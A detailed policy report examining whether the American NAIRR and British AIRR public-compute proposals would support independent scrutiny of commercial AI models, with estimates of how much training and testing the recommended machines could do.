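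The task force based its estimate on the needs of existing users of public machines. It looked at one agency's investment in advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and at how far demand had exceeded supply. It concluded that meeting demand would have cost more than $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53 million per thousand users. It then allowed for rapid growth in the number of AI researchers and added the cost of data, software and training.

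For its estimate, the task force assumed that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical researcher already using such machines. It did not separately estimate the cost of examining the largest commercial models, though the few people doing that work might have needed unusual amounts of hardware. It also wanted some very large equipment, including at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3 has.

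### Who could use the machines

The executive summary of the final report lists users at academic institutions, nonprofit organisations, and start-ups or small businesses. Chapter 2 adds federal agencies, the research centres they fund, and state, local and tribal agencies. The shorter list was probably not meant to be complete, because the task force introduced it with "to include". Still, someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that government bodies would fund the NAIRR but not use it.

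A similar list in chapter 3 and the draft law's list of eligible users also omit state, local and tribal agencies, although the law would have let officials add categories later. A state insurance regulator that wanted to test a company's AI pricing tool would therefore have qualified under one chapter but might not have under the draft law.

Both the body of the report and the draft law mention federal agencies. The draft law defined a researcher as "a person who conducts research", and a government employee who tested chatbots could probably have met that definition. But the NAIRR Task Force explained agencies' interest by describing how they used AI to improve education or detect disease. Like the British panel, it mostly thought of public bodies as users of AI tools.

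Businesses would have had narrower access. Small companies with certain federal grants could have applied in the same way as academics, while other private researchers would have had limited use of the machines for work in the public interest. Stanford HAI (2022) warned that the NAIRR might be badly equipped to decide which private research met that condition.

The task force proposed two main ways to obtain computing time. Each participating agency would receive a budget of credits to distribute to researchers, within a cap. Other applicants would go to the Operating Entity. Its staff would decide on very small requests, worth around $1,000, in less than two weeks, and expert panels would meet every three months to judge larger ones. The Operating Entity's leaders could also distribute 5% to 10% of all resources at their discretion, partly for emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

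This system would have given an interested agency considerable freedom to support scrutiny. NIST, for example, could have given its credits to people developing tests for language models without persuading a panel that the tests were better science than a new climate model. The emergency reserve could have supported urgent tests after a company released a model with alarming abilities. But an agency's cap would have depended partly on how much AI research it supported and what resources it contributed. A small regulator with no research programme would probably have received few credits, even if it had the best reason to examine a company's product.

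### The passages on scrutiny

The task force wrote in the executive summary of its final report that shared infrastructure could help all scientific fields make progress, including several "critical areas". It listed AI auditing, testing and evaluation, trustworthy AI, bias mitigation and AI safety. The same list appears in the final report's conclusion and in the interim report's executive summary. The first chapter of the interim report has a shorter version that ends with security instead of AI safety.

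The word "critical" suggests that the members considered these subjects important. But the NAIRR would have supported them, like everything else, only by giving more researchers access to machines.

In a paragraph on trustworthiness in chapter 1 of its final report, the NAIRR Task Force compared AI to other powerful tools that carry risks, and wrote that responsibility for managing the risks is shared across all stages of an AI system's life. It suggested more research on the effects of AI on society, better ways to test and evaluate systems, stronger "auditing capabilities", and good practice for researchers.

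These suggestions concern the methods and skills that auditors need, and a shortage of both limited auditing at the time. An auditor with access to a language model still has to decide which questions to ask, how many times to ask them, and how to tell a dangerous answer from a merely unpleasant one. Public researchers could have worked on all these problems using open models. The task force did not suggest who would then use the methods on a company's closed model, or what would happen if the model did badly.

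A passage about civil society in chapter 2 comes closest to describing independent scrutiny. The task force wanted the NAIRR to be a platform for examining how AI affects society. It wrote that scientific societies, philanthropic organisations and groups concerned with privacy and civil rights "should have the opportunity" to use it for "research and evaluation" that promotes responsible AI. These groups often criticise technology companies, and the task force invited them to use the machines as well as to sit on advisory boards. The draft law also made people at nonprofit institutions eligible for access.

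Chapter 3 makes a smaller but more practical proposal, which is for the Operating Entity to quarantine datasets that have legal or ethical problems or could lead to discrimination. It would also keep an archive of retired datasets, so that researchers could study different kinds of bias and test how well AI models worked with flawed data. A team could have used the archive to find out whether an open medical model became less reliable when patient records from some groups were incomplete.

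In chapter 4, the task force covered testbeds, which might seem the most obvious place to examine large models. A testbed is a simulated or real environment where people can try out an AI application. Researchers use comparison testbeds to measure one method against others, perhaps through a shared set of problems or a competition. Developers use validation testbeds to find out whether a complete system is ready for the next stage of development.

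The task force wrote that NAIRR validation testbeds were for early-stage research and for turning research into practical uses, "rather than for the purpose of validating commercial products". It may have wanted to stop companies from using a public facility for free quality control. But the limit would also have made it difficult for an independent body to use the testbeds to decide whether a commercial chatbot was safe to sell.

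The limit did not apply to comparison testbeds or to ordinary computing time. Researchers could have compared several language models on the same harmful requests if they had access to the models. The task force mostly asked the Operating Entity to connect researchers to existing testbeds and to help catalogue them. Neither budget table has a separate line for testbeds, although the resource providers' $2.25 billion could presumably have covered some.

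### How far the words got

The task force's final report uses "should" for hundreds of proposals, from staffing to the disposal of old equipment, rather than listing numbered recommendations as the British review did. A better way to judge how firmly the task force supported scrutiny is to check whether the relevant words also appear in the budget, the suggested measures of success in Appendix I, and the draft law in Appendix J.

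| Word or phrase | Main uses about AI systems or research | Budget | Suggested measures of success | Draft law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Audit" | Executive summary, chapter 1, data controls in chapter 3, conclusion | None | None | Audits of the NAIRR's resources and its users' research |
| "Evaluation" | Executive summary, chapters 1 to 3, definition of testbeds, conclusion | $5 million a year to evaluate the NAIRR | Ways to evaluate the NAIRR | Definition of testbeds; otherwise evaluation of the NAIRR |
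| "Safety" | Executive summary, definition of research on AI, conclusion | None | None | User training and review of users' research |
| "Language model" | A box on training costs in chapter 5 | None | None | None |

The interim report uses some of these words in a similar way. In explaining its central recommendation, the NAIRR Task Force wrote that the NAIRR should support research to "advance AI testing and evaluation" and explore AI's effects on society. "Safety" appears in the executive summary's list of research fields and in a summary of the government's existing research strategy. The introduction refers to large "foundational models" and notes that only the biggest companies could afford to take part in some areas of AI.

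The final report uses the term "language model" only once. This is less surprising than it would be today, because the NAIRR Task Force had done most of its work before ChatGPT came out, and it discussed GPT-3 and other large systems under different names. It brought them up when estimating costs and capacity, treating GPT-3 as an example of what NAIRR users might want to build or study. It did not ask whether the public needed an independent account of how GPT-3 behaved.

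The plan gave more weight to trustworthy AI than to auditing. Trustworthy AI was one of the four purposes for which the draft law would have established the NAIRR, and the task force suggested eight ways to measure progress towards it. These include the number of tools for trustworthy AI developed with the NAIRR, the number and influence of papers on AI ethics, the use of ethics training, and the representation of social scientists and ethicists on the NAIRR's governing bodies.

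A tool for detecting bias in a hiring model would count under these measures, and so would a paper on the faults of a commercial chatbot. But the NAIRR could do well on all eight even if nobody examined a company's model. Officials could count papers and training sessions fairly easily. They would have needed another measure to learn whether users had tested important models or whether developers had fixed the problems found. The task force offered the eight measures only as examples, so the people running the NAIRR could have added this one.

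### Ethics review of users' projects

Much of the two reports' text on ethics and safety concerns research done on the NAIRR. In the interim report, the NAIRR Task Force wanted an ethics review of every resource in the system and of the research done with it. It also wanted users to complete ethics training before getting access.

Under the plan in the NAIRR Task Force's final report, the Operating Entity and the Ethics Advisory Board would write criteria for judging proposed projects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. They would submit the criteria to the office at the NSF for the steering committee to review, then publish them. Users would repeat their training every year. The Ethics Advisory Board would also consider how users handled AI and data, and deal with complaints.

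The draft law added safety and trustworthiness to the review. The NAIRR's managers would have had to check applications and set up a process for auditing the facility's resources, the research done with them, and the resulting AI systems. A university group that used the NAIRR to train a model for diagnosing skin cancer could expect questions about patient privacy and whether the model worked on darker skin.

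These are sensible rules for a public facility, and they would have subjected some new AI systems to outside review. A start-up that developed its product on the NAIRR might have faced an audit of the product. The task force also wanted the Operating Entity to vet all resources before they joined the shared system, including models contributed by companies. But OpenAI and Google, which had more computing power than the NAIRR's likely users, could train their models on their own or their partners' machines without going through this review.

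### Studying a closed model under the plan

Suppose a civil-rights group had wanted to find out whether a company's closed language model ranked job applicants differently by race. As a nonprofit, it would have been eligible to use the NAIRR. It could have applied for a small award straight away, or waited for a quarterly panel if it needed a lot of computing time. Its staff would have completed the training, and the project would have gone through the ethics review.

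The group would then have appeared in a public register. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the register to list each project's members, research questions, methods, data and expected completion dates. Registration makes it harder to hide an awkward result, because outsiders know that a study is under way. But it would also have warned the company about the test, and the company could have adjusted its model to do well on the announced questions without fixing the underlying problem.

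Getting access to the models would have been harder. NAIRR credits covered computing time, data and other services from the providers, but the task force did not give users any right to inspect a private model. It suggested that companies might contribute tools, data or models in exchange for access to NAIRR resources, which is the nearest equivalent in the American plan to the British panel's platform for sharing private models. But a company with plenty of accelerators would have had little need for the exchange, and it could have withheld the models that critics most wanted to see.

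Without such a contribution, the group would have had to send its questions through the company's ordinary interface, on the company's terms. It could still have used the public machines to help produce thousands of realistic job applications and analyse the model's answers. With an open model, it could also have used the machines to fine-tune the model on hiring decisions and look for the internal patterns associated with an applicant's race.

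The task force wanted users to make their publications, code and data public where possible, so employers and journalists could have read the findings. A company whose product they had studied would not have had to reply, and no agency would have had to investigate. The steering committee was to publish an annual report on the NAIRR's progress, but it was not responsible for following up what users discovered about AI products.

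### Was scrutiny one of the purposes?

The case that public compute was meant for scrutiny is stronger for the American plan than for the British one. The task force made trustworthy AI one of its four goals and included it in the draft law. It called auditing and safety critical, let advocacy groups and federal researchers use the machines, and gave agencies credits to spend on their own priorities. Congress had asked for a research facility, so a proposal to inspect companies' models might have seemed to go beyond the task force's job. If auditors lacked good methods, it was also reasonable to support research on methods before asking companies to submit to audits.

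However, the charge from Congress does not explain all the omissions. In its interim report, the task force had proposed reserving resources for trustworthiness research, which shows that it considered such research part of its job. It could also have asked the Operating Entity to seek research access to private models, just as it asked for discounts from cloud companies, or suggested that the NAIRR record how many models its users had tested. None of these steps would have required new powers over companies.

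The task force developed its aims of access, innovation and American leadership most fully. It warned that talented people were leaving universities for a few rich companies, and that Chinese authors had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles. It suggested measuring success by new start-ups, patents and researchers' earnings, among other things. When NSF announced the final report, it likewise called it a road map for infrastructure that would "democratize access" to what AI researchers need.

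Scrutiny of AI models was therefore a use that the task force welcomed and an energetic agency could have developed, but the NAIRR could have met its goals without it. The draft law would have required the NAIRR's managers to set up safety audits of a student's project, but it would have placed no new obligations on the company whose model the student was studying.

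## Who asked for public compute to serve scrutiny of AI companies, and who doubted that it could?

Before either panel reported, several groups asked governments to use public compute as a check on AI companies. Some of the people asking worked for those companies. Two research institutes in New York advised the US government against building its facility because they thought it would mostly benefit the technology firms that supporters hoped to counterbalance.

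### What the UK panel heard

Five specialists in AI governance replied to the British call for evidence with *Future of compute review - submission of evidence* (Whittlestone et al., 2022), which made two recommendations. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Katherine Collins in a Cambridge machine-learning laboratory. Their co-authors, Jack Clark and Jared Mueller, worked at Anthropic.

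The five wanted more compute for academics, especially those working on beneficial uses of AI and on safety and security. They argued that whoever has large-scale compute determines which interests shape AI, and that giving academics more of it would improve "the scrutiny and accountability of commercial research" and move incentives towards longer-term benefits for society. They also suggested giving academics access to trained models through APIs.

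They also recommended that the government consider monitoring and governing the use of compute in AI development more broadly. They argued that officials need better information about possible harms and better tools for preventing them. Compute could help with both because it is easier to measure than data, algorithms or talent, and relatively few organisations supply and use it at scale. They outlined a tiered system in which government oversight would depend on the amount of compute involved.

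Only the proposal for academics needs public machines. A government could monitor companies' data centres without owning any accelerators, and owning a large cluster would not by itself reveal what companies were training.

GovAI sent the panel separate evidence with five recommendations, one of which was to enable researchers outside AI labs to "scrutinise and understand high-compute and impactful models". At least two submissions had explicitly asked for scrutiny, so the panel is unlikely to have overlooked the idea, though none of its ten recommendations included it.

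### Stanford's research cloud

The American proposal came earlier, in late 2019, when Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, co-directors of Stanford HAI, called for a national research facility. The institute campaigned with other universities for the law that created the task force. In October 2021, when the task force was already at work, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) set out how the facility could operate.

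Their main concern was the imbalance between companies and universities. In 2011, people with new AI doctorates were about as likely to go into academia as into industry. Ten years later, two-thirds went into industry and fewer than a quarter into academia. Ho and colleagues wanted to shift AI research back towards long-term, non-commercial work. Ho, King and Wald similarly argued in the Washington newspaper The Hill that a national research cloud would give a broader range of people access to the technology.

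The blueprint put less emphasis on accountability. Ho and colleagues noted that federal agencies had struggled to build computing infrastructure, and thought society would benefit if government could better test AI systems and hold them accountable. But they wanted to admit those agencies that were willing to contribute valuable, previously unreleased data in return for subsidised compute. A consumer protection agency that wanted to test a chatbot but had no such data to offer would have had a weak claim to access.

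Ho and colleagues proposed giving most faculty members at American universities a basic amount of compute without a full grant application, and letting those with exceptional needs apply for more. Their main aim was to save administrative costs, but the arrangement would also have suited anyone who wanted to test a newly released model quickly.

### Where the figure of 100,000 GPUs came from

The UK panel reported that Anthropic had "recently suggested" that the American public sector would need about 100,000 top-specification GPUs to compete with private laboratories. That is more than thirty times the 3,000 accelerators the panel requested for the AIRR.

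In its comment on the NAIRR task force's interim report, Anthropic wrote that a "truly competitive NAIRR" would be on the order of a 100,000-GPU cluster, built over several years, at a cost of roughly $4 billion for three years. Anthropic sent the comment on 29 June 2022, and officials published it with the other replies in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). Anthropic also referred to its comment from October 2021, which had already put this cost in context, so the idea was probably at least eight months old.

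The panel's account is fair, except that Anthropic did not say the GPUs had to be of the highest specification. Anthropic also did not say explicitly what the NAIRR would be competing with. It had just discussed public computing in Australia and Canada, but then compared its proposed $4 billion with capital spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which exceeded $124 billion in 2021 alone. The proposed cluster's annual cost would have been about 1% of that total, which included offices and warehouses, as Anthropic acknowledged.

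Anthropic did not show how it arrived at 100,000, so the number is better read as an ambition than as an estimate of demand. The company cited unmet demand in Canada, where researchers received only 24% of the GPUs they requested from the national system in 2022, and suggested that the task force survey American university departments to find out what they needed.

Anthropic suggested giving most of the capacity to a wide range of academics and reserving around 30% for a few teams trying to build AI systems on the scale of industry's. It argued that companies developed almost all such systems and tightly controlled outside investigation of them, so academics should have the chance to "build and investigate equivalent systems directly". Thirty per cent of the cluster would have been 30,000 GPUs, more than Meta used in 2022. These projects would have faced an extra review of their possible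 effects on society, and the reviewers might also have considered whether a team intended to share its model with other NAIRR users.

Anthropic also wanted the NAIRR to help test AI systems. NAIRR staff would catalogue existing tests, look for gaps and pay researchers to fill them. Developers, academics and the public could compare the safety of models from different organisations. This went further than the task force's final plan, which ruled out using one type of testbed to validate commercial products.

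In the same comment, Anthropic cited GovAI's estimate that a research project on bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute. Anthropic took this as evidence that the NAIRR could support thousands of socially useful studies. That is true, but the estimate also weakens the argument for a large cluster, at least for this purpose, because the $4 billion would have paid for 40 million such studies. If useful studies cost so little, skilled people, good tests and access to the models are probably scarcer than accelerators. The large cluster makes more sense for questions that require training a model from scratch.

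Three months later, Clark made the link to accountability explicit in written testimony to a Senate committee, *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage* (Clark, 2022). He accepted that companies would probably continue to build the most advanced systems, but he wanted academics to work close enough to that level to help with "safety validation and analysis", which would provide accountability for the private sector.

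His best example was Gender Shades, a study in which outside researchers found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition systems. NIST later made its own tests of such systems more sensitive to the demographics of the people who might use them. The example shows that outsiders can change how officials test a product, but the researchers did not need a large public cluster. They could examine products already on sale, and NIST already had a testing programme that could take account of the results.

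These proposals barely address what should happen when a researcher finds a fault. One partial exception among the replies OSTP and NSF published came from ACT | The App Association, which represents small software companies. It wanted organisations to report harmful incidents promptly to oversight bodies that could investigate and act, but it offered this as a general principle for AI policy and did not connect it to studies by NAIRR users.

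Anthropic had a commercial interest in the subject. It had raised $700 million by mid-2022, mainly to build its own computing infrastructure, and it stood to benefit from better tests and more trained researchers. It now has far more computing power than the cluster it proposed would have provided. Quartz (2026) reported that an agreement with SpaceX gave Anthropic the use of more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs at one data centre in Memphis. Newer chips also do more work than those of 2022, so the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chip counts.

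### Did the UK review miss an opportunity?

When the British review came out in March 2023, Whittlestone and Avin responded jointly with Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the AIRR but called the review "a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance". By compute governance they meant overseeing who uses large amounts of compute and for what. GovAI stated on its website that the views were the authors' own, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk presented the document as a joint response by four organisations, including OpenAI.

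The authors made four suggestions:

| Suggestion | Who would have new duties | Nearest proposal in the UK review |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access: people who want more compute from the AIRR must show responsible use or accept outside review | Users of the AIRR | Separate routes for small and large projects, and a suggestion to consider ethics and safety oversight of AI research |
| Reporting of very large training runs, possibly followed later by licences | AI companies | Support for research on monitoring and verifying compute |
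| Know-your-customer checks on buyers of very large amounts of compute | Cloud companies and other providers | Guidance on making systems secure, with no customer checks among the recommendations |
| Academic access to frontier models through the AIRR | The AIRR's managers, and companies that agree to take part | A platform where companies could share private models with selected users |

The authors modelled the customer checks on those that banks use to prevent money laundering and tax evasion. A provider might compare a customer's name with a blacklist, or investigate whether its computing power would contribute to human rights abuses. For training runs, they proposed starting with a voluntary trial, which they expected several companies to join. They noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain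 scale.

The authors overstated their case when they wrote that the review "does not address" how to ensure responsible use of compute or how to govern it. They quoted the review's warning that compute-intensive AI poses "novel risks", but dismissed it as a short paragraph with no practical recommendations. The panel had at least raised oversight, regulation and ways to verify how developers use compute. The authors also omitted the panel's platform for private models, although it resembles their own fourth suggestion and could have given researchers deeper access than an ordinary API.

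They were right, however, that the panel had left all of this out of its recommendations. One defence is that ministers were already preparing a white paper on AI regulation, which the panel listed among the policies that depended on compute. Five experts on computing could reasonably leave rules for AI companies and cloud providers to the people writing it. But this doesn't explain why the panel omitted safety conditions for large projects on the AIRR, or a way for the AIRR's users to study companies' models, since both concern how to run the facility the panel was asking ministers to create.

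The four suggestions would also have produced very different amounts of scrutiny. Tiered access would mostly have put academics and start-ups under review, much like the ethics rules in the American plan. Officials would have learned from reports of training runs that a company was building a large model, but not how the model behaved. Customer checks would have identified who was using the compute. Only the fourth suggestion would have let independent researchers test a company's model, within any limits the company set on its API.

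The authors wrote that a national computing facility was valuable partly because it would let academics scrutinise frontier models, but that access to companies' existing models might achieve this more directly. Some of the strongest supporters of public compute for scrutiny therefore doubted that more machines were the best way to enable it.

### The argument about dependence

The AI Now Institute, then at New York University, and the Data & Society Research Institute both study how AI affects people and who holds power over it. In a comment dated 1 October 2021, *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan*, they asked the task force to recommend against a shared computing facility.

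Large technology companies owned the computing power that modern AI needed, and the institutes saw no realistic way for the government to create a separate supply in the short or medium term. The government would have to rent from those companies, which would give them more public money and make researchers more used to working with their tools. The institutes therefore thought a programme to "democratize" AI would strengthen the companies and make them harder to regulate.

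The institutes stressed that cloud companies supply the software and environments for AI research as well as the chips, and so influence which questions seem worth asking. They argued that industry money had drawn computer scientists over the previous decade towards work that required huge datasets and expensive machines, and that a public facility for the same sort of work would reinforce that preference.

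They had some evidence that the technology industry liked the plan. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a national security commission that promoted it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Etchemendy had told the journal Science that building a facility like a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would be out of date within a few years. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that Amazon's cloud business and Google supported the bill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported it too, so an interest in selling cloud services can't explain all of the enthusiasm.

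Ho and colleagues disclosed that Stanford HAI had received money or cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. They said that no donor had been involved in their research. They had also consulted some of the critics. Brittany Smith of Data & Society attended their workshop in August 2021 and signed the comment opposing the NAIRR two months later.

AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted the government to spend the money on work that they thought would give the public more control over AI. They suggested scholarships for students from underrepresented groups, fellowships for social scientists in federal agencies, and public forums where the people most affected by AI systems could influence their design. They also wanted to support lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups, whose research often needs little computing. For example, someone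 may find a serious problem with a screening algorithm by interviewing tenants it rejected, without running a model.

The greatest worry for scrutiny is that the cloud provider may also be the company being studied, and could change its prices or terms of use if it disliked the study. The institutes gave no example of a cloud company doing this, but the UK panel later raised a similar concern about academics who relied on partnerships with companies.

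Their claim that public compute would make regulation harder is more speculative. They argued that if politicians treated a few companies as essential to competition with China, any attempt to restrain those companies would look like an attack on the national interest. That could happen, but companies could make the same argument even if the government never built a research facility. A legislature can also pay for computing while regulating the companies that supply it.

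### Renting and owning

Ho and colleagues had proposed a mixture of rented and publicly owned machines. The government would start by subsidising commercial cloud services, which researchers already knew how to use and could access quickly. Meanwhile, it would fund a trial of public infrastructure, which a contractor might build and which could operate like a national laboratory. The trial would test whether public machines could provide a similar service in the long run.

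Ho and colleagues noted that, on hardware costs alone, buying machines is cheaper than renting them when users keep them busy almost all the time. Figures from the UK Government review suggest that researchers would keep them that busy. ARCHER2 had run at an average of 88% of capacity since its launch in 2021, and Baskerville, a regional system with accelerators, averaged 82% in 2022. The review panel considered anything above 80% close to full in practice.

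The panel also supported a mix of public and commercial computing. It expected commercial cloud services to play a growing role, but not to be a "universal substitute" for public machines. Cost and slow connections between chips limited the cloud's usefulness, and some researchers also had trouble moving very large datasets. Companies sometimes gave public researchers free access to private systems, but the panel called these arrangements "ad hoc" and "preferential", and thought important public research could not rely on them.

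BLOOM was trained on a French national supercomputer, which showed that the institutes were too pessimistic in predicting that no independent alternative was possible. But BLOOM's developers still used NVIDIA's chips, and public systems need replacement or major upgrades after about five years, so governments keep paying large technology companies even when they own the computers.

Even so, a mixed system would answer the most serious worry about scrutiny. Researchers could study a Google model on a university's computer and an open model on Google's, without needing any single company's approval to use the hardware. They would still need access to the closed model. The institutes are also still right, more broadly, that a government does not give anyone the authority to make a company correct its model by buying more accelerators.

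### What public compute has been for since 2025

In early 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of data and AI, published recommendations on designing public compute. It advised governments to explore conditions on user access, consider separate measures against market concentration, provide other resources so that a wide range of organisations could benefit, and require environmental commitments. Several of AI Now's objections appear here as advice on building public compute well rather than as reasons not to build it.

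Governments could support scrutiny by setting conditions on access, for instance by requiring anyone who trains a large model on public machines to let independent researchers test it. But these conditions would affect only people who wanted to use the machines. A company with 220,000 GPUs under contract has little reason to accept them in return for a few thousand more.

Anthropic's own proposals had changed by March 2025, when it sent the White House its ideas for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025). The summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* includes classified and unclassified computing infrastructure for testing powerful AI systems, and national security evaluations that NIST would develop with the leading companies. In 2022 Anthropic had mainly wanted academics to build and study large models. Infrastructure for testing is closer to direct scrutiny,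 but an agency that develops its tests with the companies may find it harder to remain independent of them.

The British government put more emphasis on national strength. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* justified investment in compute as important for scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness and "sovereign capability", meaning the country's ability to shape AI rather than merely use it. techUK noted that the new rules for allocating public compute included a share for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but said more detail was needed.

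In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide within days of releasing them. The withdrawal made sovereignty seem more urgent. Hazell (2026), who works at Bristol's supercomputing centre, called it a "warning shot" in *UK Sovereign AI*, which discusses Britain's need for a national strategy. More public compute would not have helped an academic testing either model as an ordinary customer, because Anthropic still held the weights.

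## How much of a large model could the recommended machines train or examine?

The 3,000 accelerators that the British panel requested could have trained a model like GPT-3 in about ten days. GPT-4 would have taken them about 20 months, and the largest training runs of 2025 would have taken decades. Examining a finished model takes much less computing power, and the same chips could have run several hundred copies of BLOOM at once.

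### The panel's own comparisons

The UK Government review compared the fewer than 1,000 A100s open to British researchers with the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI used on Microsoft's cloud in 2020 and the 21,400 A100s that Meta used in 2022. Among foreign public machines, Leonardo had 14,000 A100s and the American system Perlmutter had 6,000, though AI researchers shared both with other scientists. The AIRR would have at least quadrupled the British supply, but the total would still have been less than a fifth of what Meta used.

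The panel wanted the AIRR to surpass both BLOOM and GLM-130B. BLOOM took 384 A100s four months to train, and Chinese academics and a start-up trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s in a little over two months. Each project therefore used about 47,000 chip-days. Three thousand A100s could do the same amount of computation in about 16 days if they worked together as efficiently as the smaller clusters did.

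The chemistry project that Imperial College London and DeepMind ran in Germany had a grant of 850,000 GPU-hours. That much computing would have kept every A100 available to British researchers busy for at least five weeks, or 3,000 similar chips busy for 12 days.

### Training a model from scratch

A more general estimate starts with the number of operations in a training run. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the computer does about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens, so the training run took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3.1 × 10^23.

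Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

An A100 can perform at most 312 teraFLOP (312 × 10^12 operations) per second at the precision commonly used for AI training. Chips never sustain their maximum because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the maximum, 3,000 A100s perform about 3.7 × 10^17 operations per second, or 3.2 × 10^22 per day. The first row below is the size of each training run divided by this daily total. The second row uses NVIDIA's next generation of chip, the H100, which has a maximum of 989 teraFLOP per second. The third shows the 100,000 GPUs that Anthropic proposed for the United States, assuming they were A100s.

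| Machine | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 A100s | 10 days | 620 days | 42 years |
| 3,000 H100s | 3 days | 195 days | 13 years |
| 100,000 A100s | 7 hours | 19 days | 15 months |

All these times assume that one project has the entire machine, that nothing breaks, and that the chips average 40% of their maximum speed, which is a reasonable assumption. *AI and Compute*, a study of how long training runs could keep growing, cites an experiment that reached 163 teraFLOP per second on A100s, or 52% of the maximum, and treats this as probably too high for an average. Even at that speed, 3,000 A100s would need about 470 days to train GPT-4. BLOOM's training suggests an average below 40%, since BLOOM is about the size of GPT-3 and its actual training time implies 16 days rather than the 10 estimated for GPT-3.

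*The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides another check. It estimated that machines equivalent to about 5,000 H100s would take 64 days to train GPT-4 if the chips ran at full speed throughout. This implies 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is not an independent estimate because CSET used Epoch AI's database. It also implies a speed of only about 750 teraFLOP per second for each H100. At that speed, the times in the second row would be about a third longer.

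A university consortium could conceivably have had 3,000 H100s to itself for the 195 days needed to train GPT-4. With A100s, training would have taken 620 days, a third of the machine's five-year life. The machine could not feasibly have trained Grok 4 with either chip. Developers have since found ways to get better models from the same amount of computation, so matching GPT-4's abilities today should take less computation than the original training run. Companies can use the same improvements, and have combined them with larger machines.

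The gap has also widened since the review. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computation used to train the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, and that the leading machines had more than 100,000 AI chips. At that rate, the time a public machine of fixed size would need to train the newest models roughly quadruples each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, over a thousand times the capacity of 3,000 A100s.

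However, public researchers could train useful models without matching the leaders. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* counted 165 models released in 2024 that were trained with more than 10^23 operations, up from 30 in 2022. Three thousand A100s would pass that threshold in just over three days.

Researchers who wanted to examine how models behave could often have made better use of the AIRR by training smaller ones. To test the effect of a certain class of documents, for example, they could train one version of a model with those documents and one without. At GPT-3's size, training both versions would take the whole AIRR nearly three weeks. With 1.5 billion weights and the same amount of text, each version would take about two hours, so researchers could repeat the experiment many times. The results might not hold for much larger models, but they would at least show which effects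 to look for.

### The larger machines in both plans

The exascale machine the British panel recommended would have provided more AI capacity than the AIRR, even though AI was only one of its purposes. Leonardo's 14,000 A100s gave it 175 petaflops in the standard ranking, so a machine of the same design would need 20,000 A100s to reach the panel's first target of 250 petaflops and 80,000 to reach one exaflop. On the assumptions above, the full one-exaflop machine could train GPT-4 in about 23 days. If AI researchers received a quarter of its time, the same training would take about three months.

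In practice, engineers might choose quite different chips, with a different balance of scientific and AI performance. CSET also warned that supercomputers often have unusual designs that make large AI jobs harder to run. A climate scientist with a legitimate claim on the same machine would also be unlikely to give up three months of time on it.

The American task force said its largest machine should be able to train a model with a trillion parameters, but did not specify how many chips the machine needed. That number could vary widely, because the computation required depends as much on the amount of training text as on the number of parameters. Training a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, would take 3,000 A100s about eight weeks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind recommended about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a given amount of computation.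 At that ratio, training the same model on the same chips would take about ten years.

The target was not unusually high for the time. The NAIRR Task Force's report, as quoted by HPCwire, mentions a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Google in 2021 and one with 1.75 trillion from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both used only some of their weights for each token, so they were less demanding than their parameter counts suggest. The task force also wanted each node, or individual computer in a cluster, to have at least a terabyte of memory, which matters more for examining models than for training them.

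### Examining a finished model

BLOOM's 176 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 352 of the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight A100s. The rest can hold the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. Since 3,000 chips would fill 375 such servers, the AIRR could have run 375 copies of BLOOM at once, each for a different researcher or test.

Most tests would need very little of this computing power. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. Testing GPT-3 on 10,000 questions, averaging 1,000 tokens per question and answer together, would require about 3.5 × 10^18 operations, roughly one ninety-thousandth of the computation used to train it. Generating text one token at a time leaves the chips idle much of the time, so they may run at only a few per cent of their maximum speed. At 4%, one server would finish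 the test in about ten hours.

Fine-tuning every weight requires more memory, because the computer must also store data on how it is adjusting each one. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 2.8 terabytes for BLOOM, which fits on five servers. The AIRR could have supported 75 such projects at once. Training on ten million tokens of chosen examples would take each project under an hour at 40% of maximum speed.

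The AIRR could also have run considerably larger models. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and needs four servers, so the AIRR could have run more than 90 copies at once. A university with a few servers could examine such a model too, though it would wait longer for results.

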